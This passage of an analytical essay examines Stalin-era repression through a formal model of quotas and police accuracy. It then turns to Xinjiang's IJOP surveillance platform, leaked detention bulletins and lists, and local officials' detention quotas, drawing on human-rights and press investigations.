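The ruler needs to remove only a little over 1,000 enemies in each case, so almost all the difference between the rows comes from harmless people. With perfect information, he would remove 1,020 enemies and nobody else. (Gregory and colleagues give α − θ for this case, which would be 1,000, but their formula gives slightly more because each removal also shrinks the population.) If the police did no better than a coin toss, removing people would leave the share of enemies unchanged, and he could reach his goal only by removing everybody.

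These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the Soviet Union. Gregory and colleagues estimate that extrajudicial bodies executed or sent to camps about 1.5 per cent of Soviet adults for political offences in 1930–32 and 1937–38.

Soviet leaders did talk as if they accepted such losses. Yezhov told his officials that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape. Gregory and colleagues also quote Stalin as saying, about hidden enemies in the party, that the goal would be achieved "even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies". Taken literally, this would be a terrible policy even for a ruler who cared only about power. If only 5 per cent of the people he removed were enemies, he would have to remove a third of the population to cut the share of enemies from 3 per cent to 2. Stalin was probably telling his listeners not to hesitate,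 rather than stating a rate he had calculated.

In the model, better information reduces the number of victims once the ruler has chosen repression, but it can also make him more likely to choose it. He first decides whether to hold elections or to repress. Each person he removes is a loss to him, for instance as a worker. If the accuracy of the police rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of the population he loses through repression falls from 5.1 to 1.4 per cent, so a ruler who would otherwise have risked elections may choose repression.

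### A quota met with worse selection

Gregory and colleagues rule out conflict between ruler and police from the start, so their model cannot show whether Soviet officers departed from Stalin's wishes. They therefore assume that the final totals differed from the July 1937 limits because Stalin encouraged his officials to ask for higher limits. They say this explanation fits the facts but needs further study.

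Their formula can also be applied to the case they leave out, in which officers game a quota. Suppose the ruler believes his police are 90 per cent accurate and orders them to remove 5,057 people out of 100,000, as in the table. To meet the quota on time, the officers skip the investigations, and their accuracy falls to 80 per cent. They still meet the quota, but only 557 of the people they remove are enemies, about half the number the ruler expected. The other 2,443 enemies remain in a population of 94,943, a share of about 2.6 per cent. The campaign has therefore failed, because the ruler can tolerate only 2 per cent.

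At 80 per cent accuracy, the ruler would have needed to remove 11,100 people, more than twice the quota. But he doesn't know that accuracy has fallen. If he still sees signs of opposition, he may conclude that there were more enemies than he thought and order another campaign, with the same officers under the same pressure.

Slippage occurs in this example even though the ruler accepts the deaths of innocent people. He agreed to lose 3,956 harmless people in return for a safe level of opposition, but his officers removed 4,500 and still left him in danger.

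### How well the assumptions hold

Gregory and colleagues assume that the ruler knows how accurate his police are. They think accuracy was lower in 1937 than in 1930, when officials could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock. They think it was very high in the national operations, because passports recorded nationality. But officers in Sverdlovsk and Kuntsevo attached false labels and invented offences in the national operations too.

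Gregory and colleagues also compare convictions with arrests. In a variant of their model, the police arrest people at random and convict those they then label as enemies. About a third of the people arrested in 1930 were executed or imprisoned, compared with 85 per cent in 1937. Gregory and colleagues connect this ratio with the number of enemies and the quality of information. However, if enemies are a minority and the police are right more often than wrong, the variant cannot produce a conviction rate above 50 per cent. With 3 per cent of the population as enemies, a rate of 85 per cent would mean that the police labelled only about 13 per cent of people correctly.

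Nobody seems to have been trying to separate the guilty from the innocent after the arrest. Moscow's troika spent less than a minute on a case, and almost every prisoner in Uman confessed. Arrests were not really random, so a high conviction rate could also mean that most of those arrested were guilty, but this is less likely.

Even a few new enemies among the victims' families and friends could undo a campaign. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, if one person turns against the ruler for every four harmless people he removes, the share of enemies rises back to about 3 per cent. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that eliminations may either deter potential enemies or create them. They note that Stalin carried out his campaigns in secret, which suggests that he worried about creating enemies, since a ruler who mainly wanted to deter them would have publicised the campaigns in the press.

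Terror on a large enough scale may still suppress rebellion. Zhukov (2023), using data from Chechnya and from conflicts in 71 countries, finds that government violence increases rebellion at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme ones. Beyond a threshold that varies from place to place, rebels can no longer recruit, even if the government is killing more innocent people. This evidence concerns armed rebellions, which the Soviet Union did not face on a comparable scale in 1937. Also, people too frightened to join a rebellion may still hate the government.

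The hardest assumption to defend is that the number of enemies was real and fixed. Gregory and colleagues say that an enemy was whoever Stalin decided was one, and they accept his perception of the danger. But a revolt depends on how many people would really take part, and if that share was already below the threshold θ, the model implies removing nobody. Gregory and colleagues describe Stalin as secure by 1936, with no record of a serious threat to his life or of an attempted coup by his associates, so he may well have needed to remove no one.

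They have no independent count of enemies either. They infer that there were more in 1937 than in 1930 partly from the size of the 1937 limits, which the model is also supposed to explain. Stalin's greater security should have reduced the number of victims, but they argue that more enemies and poorer information outweighed it. With only three campaigns and no direct measurements, many combinations of values would fit. They say they have shown that the facts are consistent with the model, but have not proved that Stalin reasoned this way.

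The ruler's estimate of α, the share of enemies in the population, also depended on the police. In one case from Novosibirsk, an alleged spy leader confessed and named five accomplices. If each accomplice had named five more people, and each of those another five, the police would have had 155 new suspects after three rounds. Suppose that such confessions persuade the ruler that 4 per cent of the population are enemies, when the true share is still 3 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, the share of the population he wants to remove rises from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent.

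Gregory and colleagues' model does not cover the excess over the first limits, but they offer three possible explanations for it. Stalin may have raised his aims as the campaign went on, the terror may have gained its own momentum, or interrogations may have produced new information about the number of enemies. These explanations are compatible. Officers who forced prisoners to name accomplices gave Moscow evidence of more enemies, regional chiefs used it to ask for higher limits, and Stalin, who was inclined to believe it, agreed. He could therefore have approved every extra execution while relying partly on evidence his officers had invented.

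Konstantin Sonin, one of the model's three authors, later studied a similar spiral with Georgy Egorov. In the dynamic model in their paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and subordinates who know better cannot stop a disastrous order. In 1937 many subordinates knew the confessions were false because they had written them themselves. But an officer who told Stalin so would have been admitting to fabrication and asking for fewer arrests, and both were dangerous at the time.

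## How Xinjiang's policing platform chose people to flag, 2016 to 2019

Stalin relied on his officers both to find enemies and to report how many there were. In 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang began to give part of this work to software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). This police system combines personal data from many sources and flags people for officials to investigate. Officials sent many of these people to closed camps and held them there without trial. The government called the camps education and training centres.

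Xinjiang is home to most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. In 2009 Uyghur rioters in the regional capital, Ürümqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang 2025) cites three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time of the riots and who said officials had concluded that the police missed the danger signs because they could not identify the people behind them. Police databases were not connected, so the government set out to merge them with data from banks, railways and phone companies. Officials also wanted complete information on suspects' relatives, going back three generations.

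Police procurement notices for the IJOP date from August 2016, the month Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the system.

### From a data record to a detention

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) was the first public account of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It drew on procurement notices, official reports and interviews, including some with people who had seen the system running. Human Rights Watch also obtained the phone app officials used to communicate with the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. It published the results in May 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

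The researchers rebuilt many of the app's screens and read its source code, but they had no password and did not connect to the IJOP's servers, so they could see what the app prompted officials to do but not how the central system chose people. Finding code in the app also did not prove that anybody used it. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app relied on facial recognition from the company Face++, then issued a correction after confirming that this code did not work.

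To choose whom to flag, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) drew on data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, and some checkpoints read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. The system also used health, banking and family planning records. Officials collected much of the other data by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, and the IJOP app had a form for recording what they learned, including blood type, height and political affiliation. In 2017 an Ürümqi businessman had to fill in a form that asked how many times a day he prayed and whether he had been to any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

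The system then sent alerts about irregularities: the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, a household used an unusual amount of electricity, or the system could no longer locate a phone. Many alerts reached an officer's phone as an "investigative mission", with the person's details and a form to complete. For high electricity use, the officer could choose from a menu of explanations, such as new appliances, renovation or farming, or record that there was "no explanation". He then had to say whether the police should investigate further.

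Officials decided whether to detain a person by considering the alert together with other information, such as the person's "general performance" at political study meetings. Human Rights Watch found no sign that anyone was detained on the software's output alone, but officers using it at checkpoints had less to decide. The source code listed three actions for people the system recognised there: collect information, hold for questioning or arrest immediately.

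| Step | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Cameras, checkpoints, phone detectors, meters | Home visits, phone searches, forms |
| Flagging | Comparing records, sending alerts and lists of names | Choosing what counts as suspicious, reporting people directly |
| Investigating | Sending the task and the form | Visiting, questioning, judging the answer |
| Reporting back | Storing the report | Choosing a reason, marking the person suspicious or not |
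| Detaining | Displaying an action in some checkpoint alerts | Deciding on and carrying out the detention |

In Kuntsevo, officers had started with a number of cases and looked for people to fill it. An officer in Xinjiang often started with a name and a reason for suspicion, and had to decide whether he could explain the reason away. (Quotas did not disappear, and some officials had them as well.)

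### Thirty-six types of person

The app's source code contained a list of 36 "person types" for special attention. Some had an obvious connection with security, such as people who knew how to make explosives, or relatives of someone who had died setting off a bomb. Others concerned religion, including unofficial imams, people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The list also covered people who had more children than the law allowed, had moved house, seldom used their front door or had stopped using a smartphone, and its last type was "other".

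Officers also had to check for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype, Telegram, iMessage and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic. A person who gave up his smartphone after hearing that WhatsApp was dangerous moved into another suspicious category, people without smartphones. Police had been able to game earlier targets. In this system, the people under surveillance also had a reason to change their behaviour, and the designers seem to have expected it.

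The IJOP could also flag people because of their relatives. It sent officers to investigate people related to someone who had left the country, could not be reached by phone or had just got a new phone number. An NKVD officer usually needed a forced confession to identify the next suspect, but the IJOP could use family and phone records.

People who fit one of the 36 types were not automatically detained, and most of the behaviours on the list had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system monitored everybody in Xinjiang. Other scoring methods in the region explicitly counted ethnicity. According to Kang, administrators often rated people as high, medium or low risk on a 100-point scale, and deducted points for a beard, for being aged 15 to 55 or for being Uyghur. If each deduction was ten points, a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would have 70 points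 before his conduct was considered.

### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened to flagged people come from the China Cables, a set of secret documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. They include four bulletins about the IJOP that the regional party committee's security command issued in June 2017. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated. James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched the official templates completely.

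One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers 19 to 25 June in Kashgar, Hotan, Aksu and Kezhou, four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. ICIJ confirms this total and the two detention figures in the table, and The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the same numbers for all four outcomes.

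| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |
| Total | 24,412 | 100% |

The command did not report separately how many people officials had found. Officials had taken one of the three measures against 18,485 people (76 per cent), and 16,389 of these (89 per cent) were in camps or criminal detention within the week. Some of the 5,508 had moved away, and others had died but somebody was still using their documents. This group may also have included people whom officials had found and left alone, since the command complained that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle".

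The bulletin has no category for people whom investigators cleared. They could be among the missing 419, but that gap could also be a counting error. Even if officials had cleared all 419, that would be fewer than one in fifty of those flagged. Either the platform was extraordinarily accurate or officials were not using the investigations to check its flags.

The command's instructions make the second explanation much more likely. It told officials to treat people who were hard to check as "risks within risks", and to begin a search when there turned out to be no such person. It described what to do after a check found no problem only in the case of public officials, who still had to explain themselves to their employer and sign a guarantee.

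The command also told prefectures to choose a measure according to the "harmful weights" of the tags, or labels, that the platform attached to a person. It called for harsher measures against people who had several tags or belonged to a group whose members had many. Of the 706 criminal detentions, 542 were in Hotan and the rest were in Aksu and Kezhou. Kashgar had about two-thirds of the flagged people but no criminal detentions. The same platform served all four prefectures, so local officials' decisions probably caused the difference, unless the people flagged in Kashgar were very unlike those in Hotan.

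### The Aksu list

The bulletin does not explain why the platform flagged each person, but a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gives short reasons for individual detentions. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", has more than 2,000 names. An anonymous source gave it to Radio Free Asia in 2018. To check the list, Human Rights Watch (2020) had Uyghurs abroad identify 18 close relatives on it, compared identity numbers with an official blacklist, and called the phone numbers outside China.

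A woman whom the researchers call Ms T was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when the researchers dialled it. Officials had recorded the length of each call in seconds.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, just over 200. They did not accuse any of these people of committing, planning or supporting violence. About one in five, roughly 40 people, had supposedly downloaded or shared extremist material. The other 160 or so were related to somebody who had done so or whom the police had detained for terrorism or extremism. Even by the officials' own account, only about 2 per cent of the people on the list were detained under this heading for handling such material themselves.

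Human Rights Watch does not say what share of people were flagged for each of the other reasons, but found that the system had flagged most people for their relationships and communications, or for travelling or staying with a suspicious person. Other people were listed because they had studied the Quran without permission, visited another city or repeatedly switched off their phones. One man was listed for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Others were listed merely for being "born after the 1980s" or for being generally untrustworthy.

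The researchers are confident that everyone on the list was Uyghur, although Uyghurs made up 80 per cent of the local population. If ethnicity had made no difference, about 400 of 2,000 detainees would have come from other groups. Unless the spreadsheet omitted detainees from other groups, either the criteria or the officials were selecting Uyghurs.

The list is good evidence of what officials accepted as grounds for detention. It leaves out people who had the same kinds of calls or relatives but stayed free, so it is poor evidence of how often a given behaviour led to detention.

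An official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that officials could clear people as carelessly as they detained them. In the early days, the village committee and police took away anyone officials marked as suspicious. Later, the official and colleagues rarely marked anyone, because they had too many tasks to do properly and perhaps because of their consciences. If the system had lost track of a man, they asked him whether he had been working in his fields and had not gone anywhere. When he said yes, they entered that answer and closed the task. Like the false confessions NKVD interrogators wrote, these unverified alibis gave superiors completed forms with little information about the person.

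### Written rules and learned prediction

The available evidence mostly suggests that the IJOP flagged people by matching them against simple criteria that someone had chosen in advance. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to work by conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who was not the vehicle's registered owner. Chinese officials nevertheless advertised the IJOP as predictive technology, and Mulvenon described it to ICIJ as a machine-learning system that replaced human judgement.

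The bulletins describe similar searches. In the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), the platform picked out 4,122 people who had opened and closed a phone account at least three times with the same identity card. The Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had acquired a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. A clerk with access to the same databases could have produced either list without prediction. Weighted tags and 100-point scores are a little more complicated, but officials can choose the weights themselves.

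In learned prediction, a computer uses many past cases with known outcomes to find which facts tended to go with which outcome. Predicting terrorism this way would require records of people who later committed it and of similar people who did not. If programmers used past detentions instead, the computer would learn to predict whom officials detain, a problem that also affects predictive policing elsewhere. The alibis that officials invented would make the records even less reliable.

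Some evidence suggests that the authorities wanted more than written rules. In Bulletin No. 9, the command mentioned "the adjustment of identification models" but did not describe them. Researchers linked to CETC and the Xinjiang police published work on detecting threats from patterns of electricity use, and in 2017 they helped set up a national laboratory in Ürümqi for predicting security risks. In 2019 outsiders still knew little about how the central system worked, so it may have contained machine-learning models that were not visible in the app. Facial recognition depends on machine learning, but it identifies people rather than predicting what they will do.

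### What the flags were supposed to predict

In a statement about the China Cables, the Chinese embassy in London said the centres existed to prevent terrorism, that trainees' personal freedom was guaranteed and that the measures had nothing to do with eradicating religious groups. The Xinjiang government told Kang it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and does not target any ethnicity. The police have also credited the IJOP with solving ordinary crimes, though the two cases they publicised involved a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction.

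Many of the proxies were too common to predict terrorism well. The command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) counts 1,869,310 Uyghurs, about one in six, who used Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The command was looking for people who had used Zapya to spread violent videos, and narrowed the total to 40,557 users with other "harmful tags". It listed only 32 of these under joining terrorist organisations, and thousands under unauthorised imams or people associated with them.

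Phone searches had the same weakness. Human Rights Watch (2023) examined more than 1,000 different files that were on the phones of about 1,400 Ürümqi residents and matched a police master list of suspicious files. Of these, 57 per cent appeared to be common religious material, including readings from every chapter of the Quran. The Intercept (2021) describes a police report from a leaked Ürümqi database about two couples who had 168 religious audio files between them. The police also noted that one husband had given up smoking and drinking and that his wife had begun to wear longer clothes. They sent one of the couples to a re-education camp.

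Even much better proxies would have caught mostly harmless people. In a 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, or about one for every thousand of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. If there were another 13,000 to find and the platform classified 99 per cent of people correctly, it would flag about 143,000 people, of whom only 9 per cent would be terrorists. Credible estimates put the number of people in the camps at up to a million. Even if all 13,000 were among a million detainees, they would make up only 1.3 per cent of the total.

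The proxies look more effective if the aim was different. Maya Wang, who led the research at Human Rights Watch, told ICIJ that the purpose was to screen the whole population for behaviour and beliefs the government distrusted, including strong attachment to Islam or to Uyghur identity. For that purpose, possession of a Quran recording is close to direct evidence. Alerts about borrowed phones and missing identity cards would serve another aim, ensuring that the police could always locate everybody. In an article reposted by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile, a columnist argues that a predictive model is meaningful only if its designers penalise mistakes, and that detention on this scale suggests the designers did not care about precision.

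The menus of innocent explanations complicate that argument, because a designer who did not care about mistakes had no need to include them. A police researcher who worked on an earlier platform in Kashgar gave the example of a farmer who normally bought 5 kilograms of fertiliser and suddenly bought 15. Officers would visit him and lower the alert level if they found nothing wrong. This check could correct a mistake about one purchase, but it could not show whether buying extra fertiliser was a useful sign of terrorism.

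By 2017 the standard of proof had made even the first kind of correction difficult. The command repeatedly ordered "concentrated training" for people whom officials could not clear of suspicion. An officer can check whether a farmer spread the fertiliser on his field, but not whether a woman who phones her sister abroad will ever support terrorism. One man on the Aksu list was in a camp because officials could not clear him and wanted to question him further.

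A past detention could itself become a reason for suspicion. The app's 36 person types included people who had been through political education. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre. A week after his release, he set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall, and police told him to stay away from public places. Another former detainee said that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away.

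Three years without a terrorist incident, which the embassy cited as proof that the measures had worked, could not establish whether the platform had flagged the right people. A fairer test would have followed people who were flagged but not detained and compared them with similar people who were not flagged. Some of the 5,508 people in the June bulletin could have served, imperfectly, as the flagged group. No published document shows that anyone tried this, and the command's instructions were to track down those who were missing.

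## Detention and reporting targets for Xinjiang officials, 2017 to 2026

Some officials in Xinjiang have said that their superiors gave them numerical targets in addition to the names they received from the IJOP. Much of the evidence comes from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster then funded by the US government, whose reporters questioned police and village officials during the detentions. Radio Free Asia's *Nearly Half of Uyghurs in Xinjiang’s Hotan Targeted For Re-Education Camps* quotes an officer in Karakax (also spelled Qaraqash), a county in Hotan prefecture. He said that his station learned at an online conference in mid-June 2017 that it was to detain 40 per cent of the local population for signs of extremism, such as a beard on a young man.

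The officer's village had 2,060 residents, so 40 per cent would have been 824 people. The police had sent 82 people to camps since the order and planned to send another 85 by the end of September, which would have brought them to about a fifth of the target. They had no deadline for meeting it, and the officer said his village still had the best rate in the township. He may have cared more about how his village compared with its neighbours than about reaching the target.

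The table also includes another officer from the same report and two officials from later Radio Free Asia reports, *Xinjiang Authorities Up Detentions in Uyghur Majority Areas of Ghulja City* and *One in 10 Uyghur Residents of Xinjiang Township Jailed or Detained*.

| Place and date of report | Target the official described | Detentions he reported |
|---|---|---|
| Village in Aqsaray, Karakax county, October 2017 | 40% of residents | 82 of 2,060 residents (4%) since June |
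| Shaptul, Kashgar prefecture, October 2017 | No number, but severe punishment for 80% of those arrested | 46 since June, 33 of them imprisoned (72%) |
| Village near Ghulja, March 2018 | A quota, size not given | 254 people from 1,070 households |
| Tuwet, Karakax county, June 2018 | A target, but not 40% | 3,452 of 32,000 residents (11%) since April 2017 |

The Shaptul police needed four more prison terms to reach the required 80 per cent. The other 13 people they had arrested were in camps, and an officer said they would go to prison if the police found evidence against them. His superiors had fixed the share of serious offenders before anyone investigated the cases, much as Mao's officials had fixed the share of rightists.

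The official in Tuwet is the most convincing witness to a target, because he rejected the figure the reporter suggested and then acknowledged a different one. None of the four witnesses produced a written order, and the Shaptul officer said there wasn't one. The station's counts also need care, because its articles disagree about the size of a Karakax village. One article gives more than 1,700 residents, while *Nearly Half of Xinjiang Village's Residents Sent to 'Political Re-Education Camps'* gives more than 1,700 households. If 40 per cent of the village was in camps, as a police officer said, there were about 700 detainees by the first count and several thousand by the second.

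Other sources also report quotas. In *‘Absolutely No Mercy’*, a New York Times report on 403 pages of leaked party documents known as the Xinjiang Papers, Ramzy and Buckley (2019) write that the authorities set numerical targets for detentions in parts of the region. Some former detainees have said that officials told them only that they were on a list or that there was a quota to fill. It is therefore fairly certain that some places had quotas, but much less certain that a quota of 40 per cent was common. Researchers using leaked local records estimate that, in the places they studied, 10 to 20 per cent of adults from the targeted ethnic groups were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018.

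### An order without a number

In 2017 Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's party secretary, told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". This is the best-documented instruction, and it contains no figure. The phrase recurs in internal documents from that year. The party had previously used it about taxes and harvests, where officials could check how much was due. Directives listed dozens of signs of extremism, including long beards, studying Arabic and giving up smoking or drinking. Many of these were common among devout Uyghurs.

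Even when a quota is only a minimum, an official knows when he has done enough. Chen's order set no such point, so where superiors punished leniency more than mistakes, an official was safest detaining anyone he had doubts about.

The party punished thousands of officials for resisting the crackdown or showing too little zeal. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism", over 20 times as many as the year before. Radio Free Asia's *Nearly Half of Residents of Uyghur-Majority Village in Xinjiang Held* reports that officials who missed detention quotas came under scrutiny and that some ended up in the camps themselves.

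In a directive he signed in June 2017, Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, complained of sloppy investigations, faulty surveillance equipment and failures to hold suspicious people. He therefore knew that some of the information was poor, but still ordered officials to keep up the detentions.

It is harder to say how closely this followed the wishes of Xi Jinping, China's leader. In secret speeches in 2014, Xi called for "absolutely no mercy" in the struggle against terrorism, but he did not order mass detentions, and he told officials not to discriminate against Uyghurs. By 2018 he evidently approved of what Chen was doing. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) analyses an internal speech from June 2018, in which the public security minister, Zhao Kezhi, described Xi's active support for the campaign and for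 spending on more detention facilities and staff. Local officials had not hidden the scale of the detentions from Beijing. The speech also makes estimates of one to two million detainees more plausible.

### Wang Yongzhi in Yarkand

Wang Yongzhi ran Yarkand, a county of about 900,000 people in southern Xinjiang, nearly all of them Uyghurs. He took over soon after a 2014 attack in which, by the government's account, more than 100 militants killed 37 people. His superiors expected him to prevent violence and develop the economy. He tightened security, but he said there was nothing wrong with keeping a Quran at home.

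Wang at first carried out the mass detentions with apparent enthusiasm. He built two large detention facilities and put 20,000 people in them, about 2 per cent of Yarkand county's population. He more than doubled spending on security and told a rally of party members to wipe out terrorists completely. It is unclear whether the county had a detention quota. Wang later signed a confession saying he had felt that the orders left no room for moderation.

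His other targets conflicted with the detentions. He had to reduce poverty to earn a promotion, but the camps were taking working-age people out of the economy. According to the confession, he had pursued the poverty target by forcing 1,500 families into unheated apartments in the middle of winter, and some of them were injured or died after burning wood indoors to keep warm.

Wang then secretly ordered the release of more than 7,000 camp inmates because he believed rounding up so many people would deepen resentment. He disappeared from public view after September 2017. About six months later the party announced that it was investigating him, then stripped him of power and prosecuted him. State media portrayed him as corrupt and did not mention the releases. The party's internal report said his offence was refusing "to round up everyone who should be rounded up". Officials across Xinjiang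 heard the report and the confession read aloud.

Wang may have signed the confession under duress, and the party's investigators had reason to discredit him, so the corruption charges and his stated motives are uncertain. The releases are easier to believe, because the party had no obvious reason to invent an act of defiance that it then hid from the public.

Wang's case also shows that a local official could still release detainees. He released more than a third as many people as he had put in his two new facilities, and neither a flag from the IJOP nor a general order from Chen prevented him. The threat of punishment kept other officials in line, and it must have been more effective after they heard his confession.

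### Scores for visits and reports

Officials also had to supply information, and their superiors measured this separately from detentions. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP app scored officials on how well they fulfilled their tasks and let superiors follow their progress. An official who closed tasks by recording alibis without checking them would presumably have scored well.

Much of the information came from home visits. ChinaFile's *China’s Government Has Ordered a Million Citizens to Occupy Uighur Homes* (2018), by the anthropologist Darren Byler, describes officials and other civilians, mostly Han Chinese, who stayed with Uyghur families and assessed their loyalty. A visitor could offer his host a cigarette or a beer, hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex and watch for a flinch, or bring meat for dumplings and see whether anyone asked what kind it was. He could report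 any of these reactions after one evening, but it would have been much harder to learn whether the family supported violence.

*Ideological Transformation* (Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, 2020) quotes a camp survivor, Zumrat Dawut, who said that visitors asked about her family's cooking and sleeping habits. These trivial questions suggest that visitors were collecting details for their own sake, though they do not prove that each visitor had to file a fixed number of reports. The answers could still put people in danger. In Karakax, one visitor reported someone merely for wearing a headscarf.

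Reporting targets and detention quotas can therefore cause different kinds of harm. A reporting target encourages officials to record weak signs of disloyalty about many people, while a detention quota encourages them to detain people based on those signs when they run short of stronger ones.

### How officials in Karakax justified their decisions

The Karakax List is a leaked spreadsheet on 311 detainees from one part of Karakax County, with entries up to March 2019. According to Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, the spreadsheet contains personal details of more than 3,000 people, because officials also recorded each detainee's relatives, friends, neighbours and religious contacts. Neighbourhood officials used this information to recommend whether each detainee should stay in a camp.

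Everybody on the list had a relative abroad, but officials gave this as a reason for detention in only four cases. The most common reason, recorded for 115 people, was having broken the birth limits. Officials described 91 people as "unsafe" and born in or after the 1980s. They also listed 40 for past offences, 33 for veils or beards and 25 for applying for a passport without leaving the country. Some had applied in 2015, when the government briefly encouraged Uyghurs to do so.

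Anderson and colleagues suggest that officials may have turned to birth violations because they were looking for any offence that would help them meet a quota. Extra children would have been easy to use because they appeared in official records and parents could hardly deny them. But they also consider that the government may have wanted to punish large families because it worried about Uyghur population growth. The IJOP also treated extra children as suspicious, so how often birth violations were cited does not show which explanation is right.

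In the last entry for each person, officials recommended that 175 people finish their "training" or live under neighbourhood supervision. They wanted 77 to stay in the camps, 43 of them until they had completed a year. They wanted another 41 to work in an industrial park, which may have meant forced labour. The remaining 18 had other outcomes, including two prison sentences.

These decisions depended heavily on how relatives behaved. Officials opposed one man's release because his family was sometimes late for flag-raising ceremonies or missed them. In another case, they visited a detainee's wife, heard from her son that she was out, and suspected her of avoiding them. Officials could not observe whether a detainee's beliefs had changed, so they used his family's attendance as a proxy. According to the Xinjiang Papers, officials were also to tell students that their own conduct could raise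 or lower the scores of relatives in the camps.

Some people did persuade officials to spare them. One woman on the list was referred because of the IJOP, but her employer vouched for her, which kept her out of a camp. A man with only his own word to offer denied being friends on the messaging app WeChat with a suspicious Uyghur in Turkey, and officials kept him in the camp.

### Whether the flag or the number came first

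The NKVD's officers in Kuntsevo had started with a number, but it is much less clear what came first in Xinjiang. The order to detain 40 per cent of a village, Zhu's directive and the IJOP bulletin on one week's detentions all date from June 2017. Officials may have started with the people the IJOP flagged, and the targets may have made them reluctant to clear anybody. Or they may have started with a target and used the IJOP as a convenient source of names and reasons.

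Some cases in the Karakax List began with the IJOP, while others may have needed only a birth record or a home visit. Neither that list nor the one from Aksu records whether officials were short of a target when they detained someone. The published sources therefore cannot show whether the IJOP prompted the detentions or supplied reasons for them, and the answer may have varied by village.

To find out whether quotas increased detentions, a researcher would need to compare villages that had similar numbers of flagged people but different quotas. If the villages with higher quotas detained more people, the quotas were responsible for many of the detentions. The public evidence on quotas consists of a handful of officials' statements, which is far too little for such a comparison.

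Police could find some detainees without software. In February 2019 police in Ürümqi collected Rustem Dadihan from a detention centre when his sentence ended and took him straight to a camp. The Xinjiang Victims Database has documented 50 cases of people sent to camps on leaving prison or soon afterwards. A quota could have encouraged this, but so could a general belief that former prisoners were dangerous.

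### The short detentions of 2023

*Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, an April 2026 article by Adrian Zenz that the website QOSHE reposted, recounts what Zhang Yabo told Zenz about his work as a Han Chinese policeman in a Hotan village from late 2016 to 2023. According to Zhang, local authorities received strict quotas for short-term detentions in early 2023. To fill them, officials searched the previous ten years of residents' lives for acts of disobedience. They detained people for up to 15 days for offences such as missing a flag-raising ceremony, refusing unpaid communal work or owning dumbbells.

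Zhang also said that in 2019, when he was stationed at the headquarters of Hotan county's camps, he saw county officials routinely understate to their superiors how many people they had interned. These officials had carried out sweeping orders to detain people, at a time when detaining too few put them at risk, but they now feared that a high total would make their county look unstable. If he is right, the regional leadership did not know the full extent of its own campaign.

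This is one man's testimony, and Zenz's employer, the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, campaigns against communist governments. Zenz says that Zhang supplied comprehensive documents to verify his police service, but that service does not establish that there were quotas. Zenz writes that Zhang fled China in late 2023, but Chinascope's *Former Xinjiang Police Officer Defects in Germany, Alleges Abuse in Detention System*, which summarises a profile in Der Spiegel, reports that he defected during a tour of Germany in 2025. Zenz found other witnesses to a wave of arbitrary detentions in Ürümqi after China ended its Covid restrictions. Their accounts support the claim that detentions increased, but not necessarily the claim about quotas in Hotan.

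### Prisons, the platform and work quotas in 2026

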